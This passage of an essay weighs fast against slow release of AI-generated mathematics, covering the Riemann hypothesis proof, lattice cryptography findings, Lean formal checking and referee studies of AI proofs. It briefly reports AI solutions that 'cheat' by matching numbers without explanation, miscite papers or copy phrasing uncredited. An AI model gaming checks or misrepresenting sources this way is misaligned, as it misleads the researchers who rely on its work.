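While a company withholds a proof, only its staff and the people they tell know the answer. They can start on the next problem early and avoid trying to prove false statements. This is unfair to other researchers even if the company means well, and immediate release keeps the head start as short as possible.

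Academics who work with a company can end up holding such secrets too. *AI discovery in combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) describes qtBench, a collection of 29 open problems that mostly ask for a simple rule to explain a pattern of whole numbers from algebra. In July the researchers began working with OpenAI, which ran its internal models on the problems and sent back proposed solutions to 21 of them. The researchers consider ten of these genuine. At least four of the 21 are cheats of some kind, for example because they reproduce the right numbers without explaining them.

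OpenAI included one of the 21 in its October release. Anyone who worked on one of the others in late summer had no way of knowing that a solution might already exist. People were working on such problems, and in September two new papers solved two from the collection. Cainelli and colleagues could not digest all the solutions themselves, so they concluded that it was fair to give other researchers access. They propose to share the documents with people who want to work through them, because posting them all as papers would flood the field with bad writing.

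Private knowledge can also be worth money. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, four days before the announcement. Forecasters at that point still expected a proof around 2035. After the announcement, traders became far more optimistic about other famous problems. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the odds on prediction markets of someone settling P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, before 2028 had risen from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in a week. A contract that pays a dollar if that happens would have gone from about 5 cents to more than 50.

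There is no sign that anyone with advance knowledge placed such a bet. McKenzie stayed out of the market partly because he did not think he had a better "whisper network" than the other buyers. But the secret lasted only four days. If results waited 18 months on average, as they would under the monthly quota of ten considered earlier, people inside the company would have that advantage for more than a hundred times as long.

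### A week in May

The best-known example of what fast release can do began on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians had already checked and shortened the proof. They published their version alongside the announcement in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). A week later, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) disproved another conjecture that Erdős had made in the 1970s.

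Erdős conjectured that no large set of numbers can produce both few different sums and few different products when its members are combined in pairs. If the set has n members, then either the sums or the products should number nearly n². This is called the sum-product conjecture. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 produce only seven different sums (allowing a number to pair with itself), but nine different products. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 produce only seven products, but ten sums.

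Bloom and colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts stay below n raised to a power slightly less than 2. They took their numbers from a series of ever larger number systems, in which a set can be close to a regular grid for addition and for multiplication at the same time. Their rough calculation lowers the exponent by only 0.00000087, but any fixed reduction refutes the conjecture. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

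They say that OpenAI's result inspired them to look again at number systems of this kind, but that their final construction needed much less number theory and almost all the ideas came from people. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, similarly said in June that the necessary ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find, partly because the tools were not standard for this sort of problem. Encouragement may have mattered most. In remarks that Smithsonian Magazine reprints, Bloom, who had already thought a lot about the problem, said that people are "willing to try a bit harder" when they know success might be possible.

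If so, people could have made much of this progress from a one-page announcement that the unit-distance conjecture was false and that large number systems were the way to refute it. That favors the version of slow release in which a company publishes statements and hints before proofs. One week also somewhat understates how long Bloom and Sawin had, because they were two of the nine mathematicians who checked the AI proof before the public saw it. Their case is good evidence both that access to a new proof helps experts quickly and that it matters who gets access first.

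Other people soon joined in. In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) refuted several related conjectures, and in July *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reported that a commercial model could now disprove the conjecture by itself. A later blog post, *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, looked for the proof of OpenAI's theorem that needs the least algebraic number theory. People were still trying to understand the first proof after others had used it to refute another conjecture. If the company had waited until the proof was fully understood, it would have delayed all of this work.

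### From 7/8 to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 has more consequences than most theorems do. Number theorists had spent over a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most of these consequences follow from OpenAI's weaker theorem. The proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both were among the number theorists who worked through it in the first two weeks.

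Some people improved the theorem even sooner. OpenAI's argument contains several adjustable lengths and exponents, which the model had set to convenient values such as 1/8 and 1/6. In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, dated October 10, four days after the release, Liu (2026) varied these values and lowered 7/8 very slightly. Liu also proved that no other choice of values could do better without new estimates. AI models helped with the search, drafting and auditing, and Liu published a Lean proof of the result. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) then added a new estimate and improved the result a little further.

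| Source | No zeros with real part above |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 6 | 0.875 |
| Liu, October 10 | 0.874957… |
| *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, October | 0.8748867 |
| Alpöge and Claude, November 20 | 0.5 |

The October refinements covered about 0.03 percent of the distance from 7/8 to 1/2, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded them within six weeks. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the method to related functions over other number systems. Its results may last longer, because the November proof did not cover all of those functions. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) concerned the constant Λ, which measures how narrowly the Riemann hypothesis holds or fails. Mathematicians already knew that Λ lies between 0 and 0.2, and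 the hypothesis is true exactly when Λ equals 0. The paper lowered the upper limit to 0.13963, assuming OpenAI's theorem, and the November proof then lowered it to 0.

Liu needed OpenAI's whole proof to find out which numbers in it could be changed. The paper bounding Λ used only the statement that the zeta function has no zeros beyond 7/8. It stated this as an assumption, so that its theorem would still hold if OpenAI's proof turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI had published only the statement in October, the paper on Λ could still have appeared, but Liu's could not.

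Going by these papers alone, holding back the 7/8 theorem until late November would have done mathematics very little harm. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to owe something to the October release, though not necessarily to the 7/8 theorem. Mowshowitz reads Alpöge's timeline as beginning on October 6 with a determinant that OpenAI had just published. The determinant seems to come from a separate argument about Siegel zeros. Alpöge recognized in it a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, and the November proof descends from that method.

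That separate argument was redundant, since the 7/8 theorem already rules out Siegel zeros and much else. An editor choosing ten results a month from the collection would have had good reason to put it last or leave it out. This case is the best example so far of why a company might publish everything, including the weaker of two proofs. Still, it is only one case, and Alpöge might have found the method without OpenAI. Alpöge also had Anthropic's models to work with, which few other readers of the release had.

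The wait for the 7/8 theorem would have done no known harm outside mathematics. Leech and colleagues say the theorem has no practical value. It does replace chance with certainty in some methods. The standard fast test for whether a large number is prime, for example, runs random trials, each of which wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. With the theorem, a fixed list of trials gives certainty. But 40 random trials already bring the chance of error below one in 10²⁴, which is too small to matter to engineers.

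### Faster algorithms

One might expect delay to do a lot of harm when the result is a faster algorithm. Computers constantly use the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, for tasks such as compressing pictures and processing radio signals. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On October 6 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer. Andreas Maier (December 2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, reports that on November 24 the company showed that, in the usual model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can use fewer.

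For a million measurements, log n (to base 2) is about 20, and its square root is about 4.5. The new method would therefore be roughly 4.5 times faster if each of its steps cost the same. But a count like n√(log n) leaves out a constant factor, which can be large for a new and complicated algorithm. Suppose the new method's factor were 100 times that of the old one. It would then win only when

√(log n) > 100, so log n > 10,000, so n > 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

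and 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but programmers have also tuned the old method to real computer chips for decades, and a newcomer would have to beat that as well.

Results on linear programming came out the same day. Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan when costs and limits are all simple sums, such as the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two questions that OpenAI's AI settled the big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have, which theorists had wanted for decades. Companies that use linear programming will hardly notice, because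 their software already solves most problems quickly and stores numbers with a fixed number of digits.

The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided solid in high dimensions, and the popular simplex method follows its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. The conjecture was that a reasonably short path exists between any two corners. Since it is false, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the simplex method fast from every starting corner of every such solid. Researchers had spent years looking for such a rule, and a delay would have kept them looking, although a one-line announcement would have been enough to spare them.

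Delaying the release of an algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm has no immediate use. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programs could be solved in polynomial time, but his method was too slow to use in practice. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time method that worked well, and commercial software now uses methods descended from it. If later inventors build on an impractical first algorithm, each month's delay to the first paper may also delay the useful one by a month. The harm would come years later, when people are unlikely to trace it to a release schedule.

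### Attacks on encryption

Security is the one area where people have an established practice of delaying publication. Someone who finds a flaw in software usually tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographic systems based on lattices are secure as long as nobody can quickly find certain points in the grid. Governments are moving to these systems because a large quantum computer could break most older ones. One of the papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026).

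The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra symmetry. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. At size 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial count is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a typical exponential one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and advised people to continue switching to the new systems. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

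The panel's assessment is dated November, and Anthropic published the papers on the last day of that month, so the panel had probably seen them in advance. If so, a short private review let the public learn about the attack and its limits at almost the same time. Without that review, banks and governments might have spent several days wondering whether to stop the switch.

A longer delay can do harm because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once an attack becomes available. If a company keeps a working attack secret for a year, users send another year of messages that somebody may eventually read, and the company could read them in the meantime. Digital signatures are less exposed, because users who switch schemes before a forgery method exists are mostly safe.

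Officials can warn people about a weakness in cryptography before the method of attack is published. In the week Anthropic's papers came out, US officials urged a faster switch away from cryptography now in use because of other discoveries, which remain unpublished. The Record (December 2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Users could start to protect themselves without criminals having a published attack to copy, though they had to trust the officials' claim without being able to check it.

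So a delay makes sense for some attacks, since users need time to replace a weak system. It should last as long as the replacement takes, which could be a few weeks or many years. This reason differs from the one behind slow release, because the delay would need to be just as long even if every cryptographer already understood the proof.

### Exempting useful results

A supporter of slow release could accept all this and exempt results that matter outside mathematics. The company would publish a better cancer-screening algorithm immediately, handle attacks on encryption by the rules of computer security, and release theorems about infinite groups slowly.

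Someone would then have to judge which results are useful before publication. The company knows its results best, but it has a reason to withhold the useful ones and sell them. An outside panel would gain the same private knowledge that makes withholding unfair, and it would often misjudge what is useful. Hardy, who could judge number theory better than almost anyone, wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for it. In 1977 three computer scientists based the RSA encryption system on number theory, and armies have used such systems ever since.

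Any panel would have struggled with the October release. If, like Aaronson, it knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, it would have exempted none of them. It would presumably have held back the argument about Siegel zeros, which was useful only to other mathematicians and which nobody could have guessed would help with the Riemann hypothesis within weeks. If the panel also exempted results useful to mathematicians, it would have to exempt nearly everything anyone wanted to read.

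Juhász says that many results in pure mathematics turned out to have practical applications later. Nobody seems to have counted how many, and the famous cases are a poor guide because people remember the theorems that found a use and forget the rest. The rate matters a great deal. Suppose a useful theorem is eventually worth $1 billion a year, and that a delay of 18 months in publication delays its use by 18 months. If one theorem in a hundred is useful, the expected cost of the delay is

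0.01 × $1 billion × 1.5 = $15 million per theorem.

If only one in 100,000 is useful, the figure is $15,000, less than the $50,000 that reading a result might cost by the earlier estimate. Slow release looks reckless at the first rate, but at the second the public outside mathematics loses almost nothing by it.

The calculation overstates the harm from delay, because delay does much harm only when people are waiting for the theorem itself, and applications that came late were usually waiting for something else. RSA, for example, needed computers that could exchange messages, and much of the number theory behind it was already centuries old. Publishing that number theory 18 months later would have made no noticeable difference in 1977.

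Prompt publication doesn't guarantee use, either. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon published a way to reconstruct an object from its averages along straight lines, which is the mathematics that a CT scanner needs. The physicist Allan Cormack worked it out again in the early 1960s because he didn't know that Radon had published it more than 40 years earlier. Cormack later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. His case supports the view that readers need help to keep up, whether from slower releases or from paying for more reading.

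### Proofs that nobody understands yet

When Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody, including Alpöge, understood all of it. A company that waited for a human expert to master each proof would have kept this one private, perhaps for a long time. The events of the next few days suggest what would have been lost.

By November 21, a day after the announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had rerun the computer check at the University of Waterloo and posted a 164-page draft guide, written with the help of AI models. By the next day it had grown to 265 pages. The guide, still far from complete, aims to explain the argument for the zeta function in the language of classical number theory. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. On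 November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of the formal proof that cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. By December 1, attention had turned to the next, more general conjecture, as Cook (2026) reported in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*.

Anthropic could have produced the shorter version in private, so a five-day delay would have spared readers the long one. But Rubinstein, who doesn't work for Anthropic, could not have started the guide before the release.

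People can also move too fast after a release. Cainelli and colleagues want mathematicians to digest AI-generated solutions before building on them, since otherwise badly understood papers will pile up on one another. They admit they can't control this once the documents are out. The paper on the constant Λ suggests a partial remedy, which is to write the unread theorem into the new one as an assumption. An author can then build on the unread theorem without vouching for it. This protects readers from an error but doesn't help them understand why either theorem is true.

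The best reason to publish a proof nobody understands is that the company probably doesn't know who could understand it. Alpöge recognized Stepanov's method in an argument about something else, much as Sauer recognized a favorite technique in the October papers. Suppose each specialist has a 1 percent chance of recognizing the key idea in a proof. If the company shows the proof privately to three specialists, the chance that at least one recognizes the idea is about 3 percent. If it publishes the proof and 300 specialists look, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

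The second figure assumes that 300 people look at the proof. They will for a famous problem, but they may not for a minor result released alongside 371 others, and then publishing at once gains little over publishing next year. Immediate publication would still let someone find the proof, as Cormack could have found Radon's.

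## Whether computer checking can replace human checking

A company that published everything at once would also publish its models' mistakes. Slow release would give people time to find the mistakes and understand the proofs. If computers can find the mistakes, the only reason left for slow release is to give people time to understand the proofs.

When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians have good reason to treat the proof as correct. They still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant.

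### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The miscoded version of Fermat's Last Theorem was false, so no proof of it could pass. A coding mistake is harder to notice when it makes a statement easier to prove. Take the ancient question of whether an odd number can be perfect. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors, not counting itself:

6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.

Lean's library has two lists of the divisors of n. The list `n.properDivisors` leaves out n itself, and `n.divisors` includes it. Someone who picked the wrong list would write

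`def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n`

Under this definition, n is perfect if all its divisors, including n, add up to n. But any n greater than 1 has both 1 and n as divisors, so the sum is at least n + 1. Lean would therefore accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect. The proof is correct, but the definition is wrong, because it also excludes 6, which is a perfect number.

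A three-line answer to an ancient question is suspiciously short, but if an AI model made the same mistake in a definition in the middle of 100,000 lines, readers would not have that clue. A better safeguard is to test the definition on known cases. Anyone who tried to prove in Lean that 6 is perfect would fail, because the faulty definition includes 6 itself in the sum, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls careful review and testing of this kind more important than ever now that AI models write proofs.

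*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem was about random gains that average zero given everything known beforehand, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The code mistakenly treated each gain as already known before its round, an error fixed by shifting one index by one. The expected value of a gain you already know is the gain itself, so in a fair game every gain had to be zero. The theorem as coded was therefore true, but it applied only to games in which nobody won or lost anything.

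They also found a mismatch in OpenAI's collection. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from triangles), but the formal version leaves out the dimension, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Leaving out a condition makes a theorem stronger if the condition was an assumption, but weaker if it described something the theorem proves to exist. Somebody who understands the manuscript has to work out which applies.

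Readers also need to check for added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could add a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" anything that follows from it. A Lean command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. Rute (2025) wrote on a forum for Lean users that an extra axiom can be acceptable, for example to stand in for an important earlier result, but that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust." Rute also warned about contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem. If the code assumes a number is both below 3 and above 5, any conclusion follows.

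### How much people still have to read

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. OpenAI's August release came with a list of twelve formal statements and the axioms behind each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. The file containing the list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed," so people still had to check the statements at that point.

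The theorem about zeros beyond 7/8 is close to the easiest case, because it has only nine lines and Lean's library already contained a definition of the zeta function. A theorem in a newer field may need dozens of definitions that nobody has used before. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas. Even then, people don't have to read everything. Qiu and colleagues describe a project on Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle. Its main theorem depends on 227 pieces of code, and a tool called Lean Compass selects 14 of them for people to check.

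The other 213 matter less because a wrong definition that appears only inside a proof can't make the final theorem false. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), which covers a famous theorem about the three-dimensional sphere, GPT-6 Astra wrote formal statements of the proof's milestones. Two AI models then reviewed the statements several times, and mathematicians clarified what the mathematics required. A bad statement would have wasted some of the project's $25,000. But someone relying on the final theorem only has to read a milestone if they also want to use it elsewhere.

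Some definitions are part of the theorem's statement. The classification of finite simple groups states that every such group is on a certain list, so the list has to be right. If the code had left out a real exceptional group, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. If a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, but weaker than mathematicians think. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for definitions that are too loose.

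AI models can help with this review, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 percent correctly. The formal statement failed to match its source in 110 cases, but that isn't a typical error rate, because the researchers had searched project histories for likely mistakes. Another AI model supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided the uncertain ones.

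### What referees found without formal proofs

A formal check would have caught the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals in October, and any wrong steps in the 14 manuscripts the company repaired. The best evidence about how people check AI-generated proofs comes from First Proof, the test that uses mathematicians' unpublished results.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | May and June 2026 |
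| Problems | 10, with human proofs of up to 5 pages | 10, with human proofs of up to 8 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | The organizers |
| Systems | Open to anyone, including companies' unreleased models | Four, all using public models |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 specialists, with two or three for each solution |
| Result | As many as eight problems solved at least partly | Seven problems with at least one passing solution |

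The first round showed that wrong proofs can look convincing. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." They would overstate a published result they cited, or a crucial mistake would be hidden in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, described errors that no human who knew the meaning of the words would make.

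In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), each system had 24 hours and no human help. The referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. They passed a solution if it was essentially flawless or had only errors a specialist could obviously fix. One system solved a problem about random heat flow in a new way that impressed the referees, but no system made real progress on a problem in geometry.

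The referees noticed that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments." This defeats the shortcut Klowden and Tao described, in which an experienced reader finds the hard part and concentrates on it. Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Others borrowed phrasing and labels from an author's earlier paper without citing it, which would count as plagiarism in a human submission. Lean wouldn't detect this. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new, either.

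Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings. Thirty people spent two days together checking 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, the 199-page zeta manuscript would take about five weeks of expert time. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, on all ten problems cost $117.

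The experts also disagreed with one another. To get a set of solutions with reliable verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Thirteen of the 16 were flawed. Because of this selection, that is a poor estimate of how often AI systems err, but disagreement over nearly half the solutions is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on human checking.

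The success rates from June are already out of date. By October a newer system, Ansatz, had fully solved nine of the ten problems, according to the grading in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Better models make fewer mistakes, but a reader still has to go through a proof to know it is correct, unless a computer has already checked it.

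### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that computer checking replaces very little of what readers do. In 1979 the two computer scientists and their colleague Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" and object to machine-checked proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

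Specification is the problem of matching code to meaning. Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. It works for a cube but fails for a square picture frame and for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside:

cube: 8 − 12 + 6 = 2

picture frame: 16 − 32 + 16 = 0

hollow cube: 16 − 24 + 12 = 4

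Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. But the example supports the case for formal proof more than DeMillo and Lipton suggest. Lean would have required Euler to define exactly which solids he meant. If his definition had included solids shaped like picture frames, Lean would have rejected every attempted proof, and he would have had a reason to look for the exception.

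DeMillo and Lipton are right that mathematicians can spend days working out whether a model has understood the question. They go too far in predicting that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, since by the end of November Lean had accepted proofs of the classification of finite simple groups and the Riemann hypothesis.

Computer checking leads to a regress, because the checker must itself be checked. Trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the computer that runs it. DeMillo and Lipton add the AI model's reasoning to this list, but the kernel checks the finished proof, so readers don't need to trust the reasoning that produced it.

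Their better evidence is a bug in Lean's kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known question about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which excerpts the developers' account, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. A bug like this is serious because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a false result could enter a shared library unnoticed and undermine everything built on it.

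They also write that Nanoda, an independent checker, missed the error because it shared Lean's blind spots. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), however, Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a proof could exploit Lean's bug together with an unrelated one in Nanoda. So a false proof needs a separate flaw in each checker it passes. After a repair, computers can also recheck every old proof without taking up any expert's time. The July bug is a good reason to run several independent checkers, but no reason to wait for human readers, who make mistakes too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a test that mathematicians wrote for AI models.

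DeMillo and Lipton question the utility of an unreadable proof, even one that is certainly correct. In their view, it conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. But that bit can be very useful. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) points out that without a proof you don't even know whether a statement is true. Number theorists who no longer have to allow for Siegel zeros benefit whether or not they have read the proof.

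A proof checker's yes-or-no verdict doesn't teach anyone a technique. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to add to knowledge. An incorrect proof can introduce an idea that others repair and use, while a correct one may contain no idea that a person can find. This part of DeMillo and Lipton's case doesn't depend on anyone finding more bugs in Lean.

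DeMillo and Lipton propose a test for companies. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks at its meetings, so a company could choose one theorem and send somebody to explain it and answer questions. A company that released results only in this way would be limited by how many people it had who could explain them, much as under Tao's rule of thumb. But DeMillo and Lipton don't ask companies to follow a schedule. They say mathematicians have no obligation to read what companies post, and they expect mathematics to go on as it always has. If mathematicians can ignore a large number of papers, there is little reason to release them more slowly.

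### Letting experts explain instead of check

The opposite view is that formal proof gives experts more time for the work DeMillo and Lipton value. Hales's referees spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not certify it. If they had had a formal proof, they could have spent those years explaining the argument or looking for a simpler one.

Until recently, formalizing a proof took even more expert time than refereeing it. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes Tao's report in June that AI was completing almost every formalization task in one of his number theory projects within hours. A few weeks earlier, the same tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks.

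A formal proof can also help explain the mathematics. An ordinary paper gives all readers the same level of detail, but software built on a formal proof could let a student expand a difficult step that an expert would leave closed. *Why formalize mathematics?* presents better tools for explanation as a way to keep mathematics from being lost, for example in parts of geometric topology where the specialists are getting old.

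*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) shows how quickly an expert can make an AI-generated proof readable. ChatGPT produced the main proof on October 26, and the author rewrote it to make it easier to understand and posted the paper the same month. Few of OpenAI's October manuscripts had a reader as well prepared as this author, who had been studying the problem since at least early 2026 and had already found a bound that suggested what to prove. GPT-6 Astra could prove that bound when given the statement, but did not come up with it.

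### Why AI-generated proofs are hard to read

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. Each proof could cite only Euclid's starting assumptions, definitions and earlier propositions. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each, then compared the AI proofs' citations with those in a standard English edition.

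The similarity score for two proofs is the number of citations they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five citations, for a score of 0.4. Proofs from different runs of Claude Opus averaged about 0.68 with one another, but only 0.37 with the human proofs. The AI models had a consistent style of their own, building arguments up from the foundations.

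| | Human proofs | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 314 words | 568 words |
| Citations to definitions and starting assumptions | 13 percent | about 40 percent |
| Average distance back to a cited item | 86 places | 111 places |

For one proposition about ratios, the human proof cites three earlier theorems, while the AI-generated proof works from the definition of proportion instead of citing them. Mathematicians cite familiar theorems partly so that readers do not have to go through the proofs again. Without these shortcuts, readers have to follow more steps and keep track of how they fit together. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

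Part of the gap comes from Euclid's habit of using definitions without citing them. But the AI-generated proofs still reached further back when the researchers counted only citations between theorems. The larger weakness is that nobody measured how long people took to read the proofs or how much they understood. Research mathematics is also very different from the *Elements*. The study offers a plausible reason why AI-generated proofs are hard to read, but First Proof's referees provide better evidence that they are.

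Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into two layers. One is Mathlib, which people will be able to read because they choose its definitions and organize it so that others can build on it. The other, which he calls "Mathslop," will hold results known to be correct through proofs no human has understood.

Bessis's own research suggests that the second layer would lack a way to judge which definitions are useful. He says that the theorem he ranks second among his results was shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to state it. Other mathematicians later used that framework in a 700-page book. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't determine whether those definitions are worth using elsewhere.

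Proofs may not stay unreadable for long. One reply to Bessis on the forum LessWrong argues that AI systems far better than people at mathematics could easily rewrite their results for human readers. The speed with which Anthropic researchers and Claude shortened the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this some support, though the shortened proof is still 76,000 lines of code and far from an explanation.

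### Five weeks of checking

The earlier estimate of 3.1 years for the October release combined checking with understanding. Suppose instead that every one of the 372 results had a formal proof, and that two specialists each needed a day to confirm that the statement and definitions were right. Then

372 × 2 = 744 days, or about 149 weeks,

and the equivalent of 30 full-time readers would finish in five weeks. If the definitions were so unfamiliar that each specialist needed two weeks per result, they would take about a year.

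The need for checking can therefore justify holding a result until it has a formal proof and somebody has reviewed the statement. AGMAI already allows time for formalization, and the wait should get shorter as AI models improve. The wait doesn't depend on how many other papers are waiting for readers, so the need for checking gives a company no reason to publish only ten results a month when it has a hundred ready. For a manuscript without a formal proof, a company would usually do better to formalize it, or publish it with a clear warning, than to wait years for a referee.

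The need for time to understand proofs is the part of the argument for slow release that still holds. Computer checking doesn't show readers which idea made a proof work or where else they could use it, and both are often hard to find in the AI-generated proofs of 2026. A release schedule doesn't add reading time by itself, so it can help only if slower release keeps more people in mathematics to read the results.

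## Whether slow release would keep mathematicians in training

At ten groups a month, OpenAI would need until late 2029 to publish its 372 groups of October results. Many of the people best placed to read the results by then are graduate students now, so slow release has to make those students more likely to stay in mathematics.

### How a mathematician gets started

Students of mathematics spend years on exercises with known answers before they try anything new. During the doctorate, a supervisor helps each student find a first open problem within a beginner's reach. Working on it gives the student practice at being stuck on a question nobody has answered, and solving it usually leads to a first publication. Most of those who continue then take one or more postdocs, which are temporary research jobs, and compete for a small number of permanent posts, largely on the strength of their papers.

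A first research problem has to be new, interesting to somebody and not too hard, and such problems are difficult to find. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes one source in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. Papers in this field often define a new quantity that raises more questions than the author has time to think about, so a few of them are likely to be fairly easy.

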